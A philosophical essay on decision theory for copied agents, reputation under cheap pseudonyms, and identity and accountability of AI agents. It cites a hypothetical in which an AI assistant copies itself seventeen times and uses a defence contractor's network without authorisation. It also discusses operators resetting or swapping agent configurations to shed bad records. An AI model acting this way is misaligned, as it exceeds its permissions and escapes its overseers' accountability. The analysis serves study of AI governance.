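The absent-minded driver makes the same choice twice without knowing which time it is, while copies can make the same choice at the same moment in different places. Suppose Red and Blue have to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other on the morning they wake, when they are still alike apart from the colour of their walls. They are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each wants money only for herself, and the colour of her walls doesn't affect her decisions about money. The payoffs are the ones *Functional Decision Theory* uses for a game between an agent and her perfect psychological twin.

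| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| Red cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Red $0, Blue $1,001,000 |
| Red defects | Red $1,001,000, Blue $0 | $1,000 each |

Blue's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to Red, and cooperating costs Red $1,000 whatever Blue does. Let *a* be the probability that Blue cooperates if Red cooperates, and *b* the probability that Blue cooperates if Red defects. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *a* to Red, and defecting is worth $1,000,000 × *b* + $1,000, so she does better by cooperating if *a* − *b* is more than 0.001. The theories differ in how they interpret the "if" in the definitions of *a* and *b*.

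- For a causal theorist, Red's act can't affect Blue's, so *a* equals *b* and Red should defect.
- For an evidential theorist, Red's act is strong evidence of Blue's, so *a* is close to 1, *b* is close to 0, and Red should cooperate.
- For a functional theorist, the procedure that both women use gives the same answer in both rooms, so *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and Red should cooperate.

Two copies who follow causal theory therefore get $1,000 each, while two who follow either of the other theories get $1,000,000 each. A causal theorist is still right that she would have got nothing if she had cooperated while her copy defected.

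Being unsure which of the two women she is gives her no reason to cooperate. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, each twin wants the money for herself, so whichever one she is, defecting brings her $1,000 more. In Dana's coin toss, by contrast, that kind of doubt could lead a causal theorist to pay, because a simulated Dana might care about the real Dana's money.

Red can also cooperate without agreeing that Dana should pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* compares versions of each theory that update on observations with versions that don't. In the game against a twin, updating makes no difference because the players have observed nothing that they could set aside.

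Causal theory needs an assumption about identity too. Red's options are to cooperate or to defect only if she is choosing for one player. If she counted herself as both players, her options would be the four cells of the table, and she would pick the first. Most people find it absurd to count two strangers as one chooser, but this is less obviously absurd for two women who are certain to do the same thing.

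### A common cause and a common calculation

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives two diagrams of the game for agents that run the same source code. In the first, the code is a common cause of what both agents do, and changing one agent's policy changes only what the code produced on that agent's machine. The other agent's policy stays the same. In the second, changing one agent's policy changes what the code produces wherever it runs, so the other agent's policy changes too.

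Red's and Blue's choices match because of a common past in the first diagram and a common procedure in the second. Red can't change the fact that a machine copied Mira last night, but she and Blue are still doing the reasoning that will settle both choices.

To see whether this matters, we need a case with a common cause but no common procedure, such as a well-known one that *Functional Decision Theory* discusses. A lesion makes people who have it love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without it get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the stakes are the same as in Red's game.

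| | Against a copy | With the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Smoke |
| Evidential, in its standard form | Cooperate | Refrain |
| Functional | Cooperate | Smoke |

A causal theorist treats both the copying and the lesion as past events that she can't influence. The standard evidential theorist treats her own act as evidence in both cases. Only the functional theorist distinguishes them, because Blue reaches her choice by the same calculation as Red, whereas a lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision.

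Some evidential theorists think their theory permits smoking. If the lesion works by causing a craving, a smoker who notices her craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. But this reply may justify too much, because versions of the theory built on it also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, and that problem has the same structure as the game against a twin.

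Two agents can share a procedure without sharing a past. Any two calculators on Earth give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, and someone could attribute this to their shared history, since many of the same events led to both. If calculators on opposite sides of the universe agreed, the likelier explanation would be that humans and aliens had each discovered arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could likewise arrive independently at the same way of making decisions. They contrast agreement of this kind with the matching color of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

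None of this requires the two agents to be the same agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say they take no position on what sort of thing a computation is, and they talk about a shared function only to make the theory easier to explain.

A weakness of the common-procedure view is that it's unclear how anyone could discover what depends on a procedure. We can test the effects of an act by assigning it at random to many similar people and recording the results, but we can't assign a different conclusion to a calculation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concedes that we can't yet say, even in principle, how a functional decision theorist could find out what she needs to know. The answer seems obvious when one agent is an exact copy of the other, but it becomes much less obvious as the two become less similar.

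### A year apart

Suppose Red and Blue don't play on the first morning. Red moves to a fishing port and joins a choir, while Blue trains as a nurse and has her heart broken. After a year they have different memories, friends and tastes. Then they play the game for the same stakes.

If both still reason about such games as Mira did, the year makes no difference. Each sees that the other will probably reach the same answer, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and cooperates. But suppose Blue spent the winter reading about decision theory and was persuaded by the causal theorists. She'll defect, and Red should expect this even though they share every day of Mira's life. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains, a functional theorist stops cooperating when she meets an agent with a different decision function, such as a causal theorist.

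| Red's opponent | Common past | Same procedure for this game | What a functional theorist does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue on the first morning | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |
| Blue after a year, reasoning as before | Until the copying | Yes | Cooperates |
| Blue after a year, converted to causal theory | Until the copying | No | Defects |
| An alien who came to reason as Red does | No | Yes | Cooperates |

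In the table, Red knows how her opponent reasons. In practice, she has much better evidence about how Blue reasons than about how the alien does, because she remembers being taught to think the same way Blue was. So a shared past is good evidence of a shared procedure, and Red might sensibly refuse to cooperate with an alien whose reasoning happened to match hers without her knowing it. Once she knows her opponent's procedure, though, a shared past gives her no further reason to cooperate.

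Similarity can also come in degrees. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* considers two agents whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated. If one agent supposes that her procedure outputs "cooperate", she should give the other an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. With Red's payoffs, and the same chance of a match if she defects, cooperating would be worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000.

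Red needs to know how far Blue's answer would vary with her own, and she can't get that figure from a record of how often they agree. If two strangers each defect nine times out of ten, for unrelated reasons, they will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of games. Yet each has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating whatever the other does, so *a* − *b* is zero and neither has any reason to cooperate.

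### The person and the procedure

Carlsmith simplifies the game by imagining an AI system in a deterministic simulation, with a perfect copy far away that receives exactly the same inputs. Whatever the original writes on its whiteboard also appears on the copy's, so any attempt to make the two boards differ will fail. He thinks defecting against the copy would be crazy. He also finds the situation close to magic, because it seems to let an agent move a distant hand by moving its own.

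Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, replied to him that the sense of magic comes from using "you" for a single body. If two exact copies are in matching rooms, Soares sees no further fact about which one is you, so "you" refers to both, and it is hardly surprising that both hands move. Once the copies see different things, each can use "me" to mean only itself.

Cooperation requires much less than this. Soares distinguishes the whole person, with everything she has seen and learned, from the smaller procedure she uses to decide. A predictor of modest ability might be able to tell that you will take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but not what you would draw if someone handed you a pen. The predictor would have to reproduce your whole mind to foresee the drawing, but only has to follow a short piece of reasoning that you share with many other people to foresee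 your choice of box.

His other example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a stag together, which is better for both. Anyone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Two people sitting across a room from each other recognise the game, think a little about what the other will do, and both choose the stag. Soares thinks it would be odd for either to say "I controlled your choice", because the same calculation determined what both of them did.

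A different task shows how little they share. Suppose each must draw a picture that will make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the pictures are identical. Even if both aim for something obvious, their pictures will almost certainly fail to match, because a drawing depends on much that only one of them knows.

Soares also gives an arithmetic example in which you check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bet on the answer. Later he tests whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same check. It would be strange to say that his longer calculation caused your bet. He thinks of himself as a longer calculation that contains a short one, so he denies that he personally controls the past in Newcomb's problem. He does accept that the box is full because the short calculation's result is to take one box.

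### How personal details get in

A person can decide a simple game by the payoffs alone, or she can let the rest of her life affect the answer. Suppose Red decides by the payoffs, but Blue has only a 60 per cent chance of doing the same. Otherwise Blue decides by how her week has been. Red's answer then carries over to Blue with probability 0.6, so *a* − *b* is 0.6.

That is more than enough if Blue's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to Red. But if it is worth only $2,000, and cooperating still costs Red $1,000, she needs *a* − *b* to be more than 0.5. She should then cooperate if there is a 60 per cent chance that Blue decides by the payoffs, and defect if the chance is 40 per cent. If Red herself decides by how her week has been, she learns nothing about Blue from her choice, however carefully Blue has thought about the payoffs.

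Many differences don't have this effect. Carlsmith would still cooperate if he had a blue hat and his copy a red one. He would cooperate even if the copy's makers had given it quite different goals, provided that his choices and the copy's remained closely correlated and cooperation was worth enough to him. The two would then pursue their different goals in the same way.

He is more careful about a light that signals that his copy has already chosen. The copy saw no such light. Some people who see one start to think that nothing they do can matter any more, and they defect. Unlike a hat, the light leads them through reasoning that the copy never went through.

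Carlsmith's sense of control is strongest when he could act on any whim and the copy would still have done the same. Two slightly different people who played the game for toy money, choosing by puns or by spinning round with their eyes shut, would soon stop matching. He doesn't think this undermines the case for cooperating when the money is real, because what matters is whether their choices correlate under the actual stakes, and people with a lot to gain have less reason to act on whims.

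### Is the dispute about words?

If a squid-like creature ten light years away ran Carlsmith's decision procedure, he would feel that he was controlling something else very far away. He expected this to keep feeling magical, because he identifies with his full self. He could also imagine feeling, in the stag hunt, that he controlled what a good enough predictor would do. He asked Soares, doesn't a person control the output of his own procedure?

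Soares reversed this and said that the procedure controls what he does. He can't make it recommend taking both boxes, and nothing peculiar to him affects its answer. But he accepted that someone still torn between the theories is in a different position. Arguments this person has just heard and quirks of his character may determine what he does, so his procedure includes much more of him. Soares wouldn't object to saying that such a person controls the procedure's output.

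Carlsmith suspected that he and Soares would soon be arguing about how best to talk about the question. He found Soares's way of talking coherent and wasn't much attached to his own. Soares conceded that the question might be about how we define "you", but he would defend his definition.

Carlsmith's suspicion looks right about these two. Both would cooperate with the copy, and neither would expect a stranger who reasons well about games to draw the same picture. Their disagreement with a causal theorist is different, because two copies who agree with her each get $999,000 less than copies who cooperate.

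Red and Blue can be different people after a year apart, partly because of what each has been through, and still use the same calculation to decide what to do in a game. So their exchange doesn't count against the history view either.

### An agent as a policy

A bolder view identifies the agent with the shared procedure. In *Algorithmic Idealism III*, the physicist Sienicki (2025) postulates that an agent's identity consists in the consistency of its decision-making, not in its body or location. A policy π maps the agent's current "self-state" to an action. If a machine duplicates or teleports an agent, every resulting copy with the same π is the same agent, and an agent persists over time as long as its policy does.

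On this view, Vera and Nell are one agent because they have the same policy, even though only one of them spoke to Tom. This is a far stronger claim than the state view, which is only that they should make the same choice. It also leaves no obvious way to tell who owes Tom a lift.

Sienicki writes the equivalence of copies as π(*S*¹) = π(*S*²), where *S*¹ and *S*² are the self-states of two copies. A shared policy doesn't guarantee this equality. Two copies with the policy "take an umbrella if it is raining" will act differently if one is in rainy Leeds and the other is in sunny Rome. The converse also fails, since people with quite different policies can both leave their umbrellas at home. Identical copies satisfy the equation on the first morning because both their states and their policies match.

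The postulate builds on Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), which identifies an agent at a given moment with its self-state rather than its policy. A self-state is an abstract pattern that every exact copy realises, so an agent with many copies is that pattern, not one particular copy that doesn't know which it is. Red and Blue would stop being the same agent in this sense as soon as they saw different walls, whereas on Sienicki's postulate they could remain one agent for years. Müller doesn't offer this as a theory of persisting people. In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, he defends the view by arguing that it can predict what an agent should expect to experience next without any concept of a self.

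In an August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), Sienicki withdraws earlier claims about personal identity. He now says that two things can carry the same information without being numerically the same person, and that calling an uploaded copy the same person requires a separate theory of identity. This correction applies equally to copies that share a policy.

### Which procedure is it?

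There is a good argument for thinking of an agent as a procedure, at least when it deliberates. Imagine five distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5, that may contain copies of one agent. Each copy uses the same procedure to choose a whole number and writes it on a blackboard. A room contains a copy exactly when its number differs by at most one from the procedure's output. If the output is 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 contain copies. If it is 1, only rooms 1 and 2 do, and if it is 7, all five rooms are empty.

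No copy can sensibly think of itself as a fixed thing that controls the others, because the choice determines whether that copy exists. But the procedure gives an answer whether or not anyone is in the rooms to write it down.

But Sienicki's definitions make it hard to say which procedure a given copy is running. He counts the policy as part of the self-state, along with beliefs, memories and the current observation, and he allows experience to adjust the policy. Yet his postulate about identity requires the policy to stay the same, so an agent who learned a better way of choosing would apparently no longer be the same agent.

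Blue's winter of reading raises the same difficulty. We could say that the books gave her a new procedure, or that they were an input to the one she already had, which is to consider arguments and act on those she finds convincing. On the second description she and Red still share a procedure, but different inputs now lead it to different answers, so Red would be foolish to cooperate. Any agent that learns fits both descriptions, much as any history can count as a state if we let the state contain enough. Red's decision doesn't depend on which description we prefer, because she only needs to know whether Blue's answer, given what Blue has learned, is still correlated with hers.

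An agent's own decisions can also make it lose track of its copies. On Monday it might decide to reason by a different theory starting on Tuesday, so that one procedure picks its successor. Or it might try to choose as if it knew almost nothing, as updateless theories seem to recommend, so that its policy covers as many situations as possible. It would then have to consider so many possible observations that no actual copy could finish the calculation, so the procedure wouldn't control what any copy does.

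Even the time spent thinking makes a difference. Suppose Red and Blue follow the same rules of reasoning, but Red stops after ten minutes and Blue carries on for an hour. At ten minutes both have concluded that they should cooperate, and Red does. Blue then works out what Red has done, treats that choice as settled, and sees that she can get $1,001,000 by defecting. But if Red can foresee that Blue will go on thinking, Red will defect as well, and Blue will get $999,000 less than if both had cooperated.

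## Should others judge an agent by its record or by its present state?

Red could work out what Blue would do because the two women reasoned alike. A stranger who deals with one of them usually has less information, perhaps only a record of what she has done under her name.

Suppose traders in an online market swap goods by post, and each can send sound goods or junk. If both send sound goods, each gains 3, and if both send junk, each gains 1. If only one sends junk, she gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each swap is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round pairs the traders with new partners at random, and each trader can look up the record of the name she is dealing with.

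### What a new name must cost

The traders might adopt permanent punishment: once a name has sent junk to a trader in good standing, everyone sends junk to that name forever. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit that arrives a round later. An honest trader gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 5 now and then 1 in every later round, because the best she can do is send junk back. Honesty pays at least as well if

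3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Traders who care enough about later rounds will therefore stay honest.

If a trader can drop her name for nothing and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts, she can send junk and collect 5 in every round, however patient she is. If she must pay a fee *F* for a new name as soon as she cheats, she gets 5 − *F* per round by cheating and 3 by being honest, so the fee must be at least 2 to keep her honest. If she pays the fee a round later, it must be at least 2/δ, or 2.5 when δ is 0.8. In both cases δ must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise she would cheat and keep her ruined name.

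Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem when online markets were new. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined other groups with new stories.

Markets can survive free names if newcomers have to accept worse terms at first. In the swapping game, a newcomer might have to send sound goods in her first round and accept junk in return. A cheat who comes back under a new name then gets 0 in the next round instead of 3. If newcomers are rare, this loss, discounted to 3δ, at least matches her gain of 2 from cheating when δ is 2/3 or more. But honest newcomers also have to accept junk in their first round, and each time one does, the two traders gain 5 between them instead of 6.

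Friedman and Resnick prove that a large market with free names and occasional mistakes can't do significantly better than by imposing dues on newcomers. In their model, mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round to each player. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the market can reliably achieve at most about 0.95. A threat that everyone will stop cooperating after any defection would avoid the dues, but a single mistake would then end cooperation throughout the market.

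Charging a fee is simpler, but money matters more to some people than to others. If a rich trader cares about a pound only a hundredth as much as a poor one does, the fee has to be a hundred times as high to deter her, and poor traders will stay away. Friedman and Resnick prefer to let each person have only one trusted pseudonym per market. Their scheme uses encryption, but it works like a sealed envelope. A trader writes her chosen name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. An intermediary checks who she is and that she hasn't applied before, then signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. She can now prove that she has a certified name, but even the intermediary doesn't know which name it is.

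Later work also finds that cooperation depends on there being a cost to hiding or changing one's name. In an experiment by the economist Kamei, groups failed to cooperate when members could hide their identities for free, but almost everyone disclosed them and cooperated when hiding had a cost. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* finds that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, is stable against players who change their names only if new identities cost enough.

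### Two traders with one state

These results explain why a market needs lasting records, but not what a trader can infer from a record about the person it describes. Suppose Petra once sent a customer junk and kept his £40, while Joan has always traded honestly. An illness has since left Joan's brain exactly like Petra's, including an apparent memory of the fraud, and both women are now firmly resolved not to cheat. They are a same-state pair with different histories.

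Other traders can use Petra's record as evidence about what she will do next. Suppose half the traders in the market are careful people who send junk by mistake in 2 per cent of swaps, and the other half are crooks who send it in 50 per cent. A crook is then 25 times as likely as a careful trader to send junk in any given swap. A stranger who knows only that Petra sent junk once should put the probability that she is a crook at 25/26, and the probability that she will send junk next time at about 48 per cent.

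But if the stranger could examine Petra's present state and see that she is now a careful trader, the figure would fall to 2 per cent, the same as for Joan. In the terms used for Ann's coin, an agent's present state and policy are sufficient for predicting her next act, so her history adds nothing to the prediction. A bad record should therefore stop counting as evidence once people know that the agent has changed.

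Forgiving people on this basis can make cheating profitable, though. Suppose Petra could take a pill that made her honest, and the traders forgave anyone who had taken it. She could cheat today for a gain of 2, take the pill tonight and go on trading at 3 per round. The pill would have to cost at least 2 to deter her, just as a new name would. A person could profit from this only once, because she would be honest afterwards, but someone who runs a computer program could restore the old version and cheat again.

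Traders who want to deter cheating therefore have a reason to keep punishing Petra after she reforms. They have no such reason to punish Joan if they know the facts, because she never committed fraud. This treatment is consistent with the state view of choice. A trader who has looked up the two records has them in her own decision state, so she can treat Petra and Joan differently even though nothing in their minds distinguishes them.

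Blame and debt also depend on what happened. Petra owes her customer £40, however honest she has become, while Joan owes him nothing, even if she feels just as guilty. The table covers the case where the traders know who sent the junk.

| What the traders want to know | Petra | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Will her next parcel be junk, judging by her present state? | 2 per cent chance | 2 per cent chance |
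| Would punishing her help to deter fraud? | Yes | No |
| Does she owe the customer a refund? | Yes | No |

Only the first question is about their present states. The other two depend on a connection to the fraud, but that doesn't show the connection must be identity.

### If agents last only seconds

Many philosophers take that step, and hold that someone can be responsible for a past act only if she is the agent who did it. Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that she could be responsible in most of the ways that matter even if each agent lasted for only a few seconds. He starts from ways in which people already answer for what others do:

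- They can be complicit, as a getaway driver is when a gang carries out a killing together.
- They can be indirectly responsible, if they hand a gun to someone who will foreseeably use it.
- They can be open to criticism for their character. If identical twins both drive home drunk and one kills a child, the other was only lucky, and their family can fairly ask what the death reveals about both of them.
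- They can be liable without being at fault. A new president may have to apologise for a predecessor's war, and someone who inherits drug money may have to give it up.

Sebo then compares a person's successive selves to American administrations. Each administration has only a few years in office, so it has to continue much of what earlier ones began and plan for what later ones will accept. A self that is in charge for four to eight seconds is under much more pressure to do the same, and it also shares its predecessors' memories, habits and aims. It is therefore usually complicit in what they did and can be criticized and held liable for it.

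Sebo applies this to three unfaithful husbands. The first has been half-planning an affair all along, at home and at work. The second wants one only when he is out at a bar, and hides the affair afterward because he is afraid of losing his family. The third discovers this desire on a trip to Las Vegas and confesses as soon as he gets home. In Sebo's view, the self who comes home is complicit in the affair in the first case, only in the cover-up in the second, and in neither in the third. All three husbands are still liable and at least somewhat open to criticism, so none can fully excuse himself by saying that someone else did it.

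Sebo thinks his theory explains these differences at least as well as theories on which agents last for years. But his opponents can explain much of the same pattern by what each husband intended, what he could have foreseen and what he did next. The cases do less to show that agents are short-lived than to show that someone who believes this can still hold people responsible for the past.

If Sebo is right, neither Petra's present self nor Joan's sent the junk. Their dispositions match, so they are equally open to criticism for their characters. But only Petra's present self has £40 that her earlier self took. If Petra had given the money to Joan, Joan might have to return it, as an heir might. Sebo's account therefore doesn't require a lasting agent, but it still depends on facts about the past that nobody could find in either woman's present state.

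### Names and configurations

An artificial agent can keep its name while its state or its stored past is replaced. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation systems lack a sound basis when applied to language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks. Such an agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a store of memories, and its operator can replace any of these separately. Ratings usually attach to a registered name or account, but the agent's behaviour depends on the configuration behind it.

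Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this gap.

| What the operator does | Name | Configuration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts a badly rated agent as a new one | New | Same | The bad record disappears |
| Changes the model or instructions behind a trusted name | Same | New | The good record now describes a different agent |
| Copies a trusted agent, alters the copy and runs it separately | New | Similar | The copy may win trust because it resembles the original |

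The top row is the cheap-pseudonym problem again. Hu and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick for the claim that cooperation collapses when agents can easily take new names. This overstates the result, because much cooperation survives if newcomers must accept worse treatment until they build a reputation.

The case in the middle row undermines a record as evidence, but it need not undermine deterrence. An operator who has spent a year building a good reputation could then install a program that cheats, but like any other trader, she won't cheat if she would lose enough future business. Hu and colleagues accept that people can hold operators responsible today. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate work to other agents, and impossible where an agent pays for its own computing and has no owner.

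Hu and colleagues doubt that a penalty could deter the agent itself, partly because the model's parameters don't change while it is in use. If someone writes into an agent's working text that it has been in jail, it may produce words of remorse, but the effect disappears when the text is cleared. They also cite a survey of 3,559 people, who wanted to punish AI systems for wrongdoing while recognising that punishment would neither deter the systems nor give them what they deserved.

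The jail example counts against reforming an agent by punishing it, but not against deterrence, which has to work before the act. To be deterred in the swapping game, a trader doesn't need to remember past punishment or be able to feel pain. She only needs to know the rules and give enough weight to what will happen later. An agent that can read the market's rules could meet the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because an agent that cares only about finishing its present task has no stake in what happens to its name tomorrow, so its δ in the game is zero.

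Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Legal scholars have proposed treating each personality as a separate person, treating the personalities as symptoms, or holding the body to account. Courts have moved among these approaches without settling on one. Holding the body to account could mean blaming a personality that remembers nothing of the crime and would never have committed it.

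Their own proposal is to monitor agents while they work, stop them when they break the rules, and tie each agent's name cryptographically to its configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. This suits a record that serves as evidence, but it would make deterrence harder, because an operator could erase an agent's bad record by changing one line of its instructions. Unless the evaluation caught the problem, the market would have to charge a fee for the change or give the altered agent worse terms until it built a good record. Many agents also add to their memories constantly, so someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to count.

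### Which agent should pay?

*How to Count AIs* starts from legal needs. In its opening story, set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Nobody can establish which agent approved this, and some of the agents no longer exist.

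The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart so that a penalty falls on the one whose behaviour it is meant to change. It argues that the law needs both, because the people who use agents often can't foresee or supervise what they do.

It explains thick identification with another pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does, and the law has to punish both. How many agents to count therefore depends on what the twins care about. By this standard, even two programs with nothing in common except a goal could count as one agent.

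This way of counting makes sense for deterrence, but it can't determine who owes a debt. A Brazilian court ordered identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it. The order made sure someone supported the child, but only one twin was the father, regardless of what either cared about.

Since nobody can yet read an AI system's goals reliably, the article proposes a legal entity called an *A-corp*. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, using a secret digital key to sign contracts and spend money. The systems in charge could give others limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every action under the A-corp's key would count as the A-corp's own, so it couldn't blame a rogue assistant. Investigators could trace permissions back without asking whether the same agent had been present throughout.

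An A-corp would have its own money and computing power, which its agents need to pursue their goals. The prospect of losing these would discourage cheating, as the price of a new name does. In the swapping game, an A-corp with assets worth less than 2 could still gain by cheating even if it then lost everything. The article favours limited liability, which normally protects an owner's other wealth, but notes that courts can make owners pay when they have put too little money into a company.

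The article also predicts that A-corps will come to act as coherent agents, because those whose managers let in systems with conflicting goals will waste their resources and fail. This is an economic argument, and no A-corps exist yet to test it. Hu and colleagues think the proposal may help but point out that it rearranges liability without making an AI agent itself answerable to its reputation.

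### Memory without authority

Even with a responsible owner, customers and suppliers need to know which of several copies can act for the agent they dealt with. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, identify a long-lived agent with its recorded identity, its memory and the code it runs on, all of which can develop over time. They treat the language model and the computer as replaceable. They argue that a system with the same memories counts as the same agent after a move only if it also has a traceable line of descent from the original and authority to continue it.

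The software stops the old system, copies its state and checks the copy before letting the new system take over. It also raises a serial number at each handover so that participating services can reject messages from the old system. In a supervised study, agents carried simple arithmetic tasks from one system to another and back seven times. After all 14 handovers, the old system refused to resume work.

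Two copies may therefore have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, even though only one has authority to continue. Like Vera and Nell, they can't find the difference by examining their memories. Zhao and Zhao use "identity" in a practical sense and make no claim about personhood. Zhao and Zhao's safeguards depend on honest administrators and cooperating services. A stolen copy with working passwords could still act in the agent's name unless the services that accept those passwords cancelled them.

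Deciding which copy of an agent has authority to act does not settle which is responsible for what the agent did before it was copied. Suppose an agent orders £500 worth of parts, and its operator then makes an exact copy. Both now remember placing the order. The supplier could be paid twice, or not at all if each copy leaves the bill to the other. A rule that only the authorised copy owes the money would prevent double payment, but the operator could then move the business to the other copy under a new name and let the authorised one run out of funds. Zhao and Zhao leave responsibility among copies that run at the same time to a future policy. If an A-corp had placed the order, it would owe the £500 whichever copy held its key, and the supplier could collect from its assets without finding out which copy had dealt with him.

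## Can any test show whether a past is part of an agent's identity?

A supplier can collect his £500 from a company without knowing which copy of its agent placed the order. Tom may care more about who he is dealing with. Suppose he has lost the note with Vera's number. On Friday morning he texts both women, who are still a same-state pair, and tries to work out from their replies which one promised him a lift.

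### Why questions can't tell the women apart

Tom will fail, for these reasons:

1. Both women have the same decision state and the same policy, so each is equally likely to give any particular answer to his first question.
2. Their brains also update in the same way. If both have received the same question and given the same answer, their states match again.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later question. Any series of answers is therefore as likely to come from Vera as from Nell.

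Suppose Tom starts out 50 per cent sure that the first phone is Vera's. A reply should change his odds only if one woman is more likely than the other to send it. The two women are always equally likely to send any given reply, so after a thousand questions he is still 50 per cent sure.

The women's answers can differ without helping Tom. If each has a 90 per cent chance of replying "Yes, I promised" and a 10 per cent chance of replying "I'm not certain", their answers will differ 18 per cent of the time, but the uncertain one is equally likely to be Vera or Nell.

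The argument assumes that both women receive the same inputs. If a passer-by greets Vera by name but not Nell, Vera may write something that Nell doesn't. That difference comes from the greeting, since Nell would have been just as likely to write the same thing if he had greeted her.

Agents that seem to be in the same state sometimes behave differently. For example, two lifts in different buildings are each standing at the third floor with no buttons lit. In both buildings, people on the first and fifth floors press the call button at the same moment, and one lift goes up while the other goes down. This happens because each lift stores the direction in which it last travelled and keeps going that way when called from both directions. "Third floor, no buttons lit" was therefore an incomplete description of the lifts' states. Once the description includes the stored direction, lifts in the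 same state behave alike.

The engineer learns from this experiment what her description left out, but not whether a lift's past journeys help make it the lift it is. Similarly, if Vera reliably paused longer than Nell at the mention of Tom's name, a neuroscientist would look for a present difference between their brains. If he found one, he would conclude that they had never been a same-state pair.

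As with the state view, evidence could count against this argument only if a state is limited to what is in the agent now. Suppose everyone who had visited Leeds sneezed at noon, and nobody could find anything in their bodies to explain it. The past would then seem to affect behaviour directly, but scientists could never be certain they hadn't overlooked a trace. Even if they were certain, they would have discovered a law connecting visits with sneezes, and they still wouldn't know whether a visit to Leeds is part of who someone is.

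The argument doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Someone who thinks Vera and Nell are one agent can't find evidence for that in their replies, since two distinct agents with the same state would send the same replies with the same probabilities.

### What records can establish

Tom could do better by asking his phone company which number he was talking to in March. The promise left traces outside the two women, and the argument about same-state pairs doesn't apply to those traces. Records like this can establish *provenance*, meaning where a state came from, as distinct from what it contains.

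The women may want to see the record too. Suppose Tom tells them that only one of them made the promise, so each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she did. Each would lose 10 units of enjoyment by giving up the beach to drive him, and breaking a promise she had really made would be as bad for her as losing 30. Without the record she will drive, since going to the beach would mean an average loss of 15. If she could see the record first, she would drive only if she had promised, and her average loss would be 5. She would therefore give up to 5 units to see it. A woman who minds only about breaking promises she seems to remember would give up nothing, because the record can't change what she seems to remember.

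An experimenter can therefore tell from an agent's choices whether it cares about its actual past. But Vera and Nell would offer the same amount, so their offers don't reveal which of them promised. Caring about a past also doesn't make it part of who someone is. A collector may pay extra for a violin because a famous musician once played it, but that doesn't make the violin's past part of the collector's identity.

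*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to use records to check changes in AI agents that keep memories and beliefs over long periods. Whoever wants to replace an agent's old state with a new one submits both states, along with evidence about who authorised the change and where any new information came from. Software then checks this evidence against the agent's rules and returns "valid" if every check succeeds, "invalid" if something contradicts the rules, and "indeterminate" if necessary evidence is missing.

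They prove that nobody can tell whether a successor is authorised by examining the new state alone. Two requests to take over as an agent's successor could have exactly the same new state, with one signed by an authorised person and the other genuinely signed by somebody the agent's rules exclude. An examiner who sees only the state has to treat the requests alike, so if she accepts the authorised one with probability 0.8, she also accepts the unauthorised one with probability 0.8. The reasoning is the same as for Vera and Nell, with a signature in place of a promise.

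Records can mislead as well. If a thief copies both the state and the complete authorised record, anyone who later checks the files will see exactly what the rightful successor's files would show. Catching the thief, as He and Yu note, would require some way to authenticate the system while it is running. A genuine line of descent isn't enough either. If an official with the power to amend an agent's rules deletes one that nobody is allowed to delete, the software should reject the result even though every signature is real.

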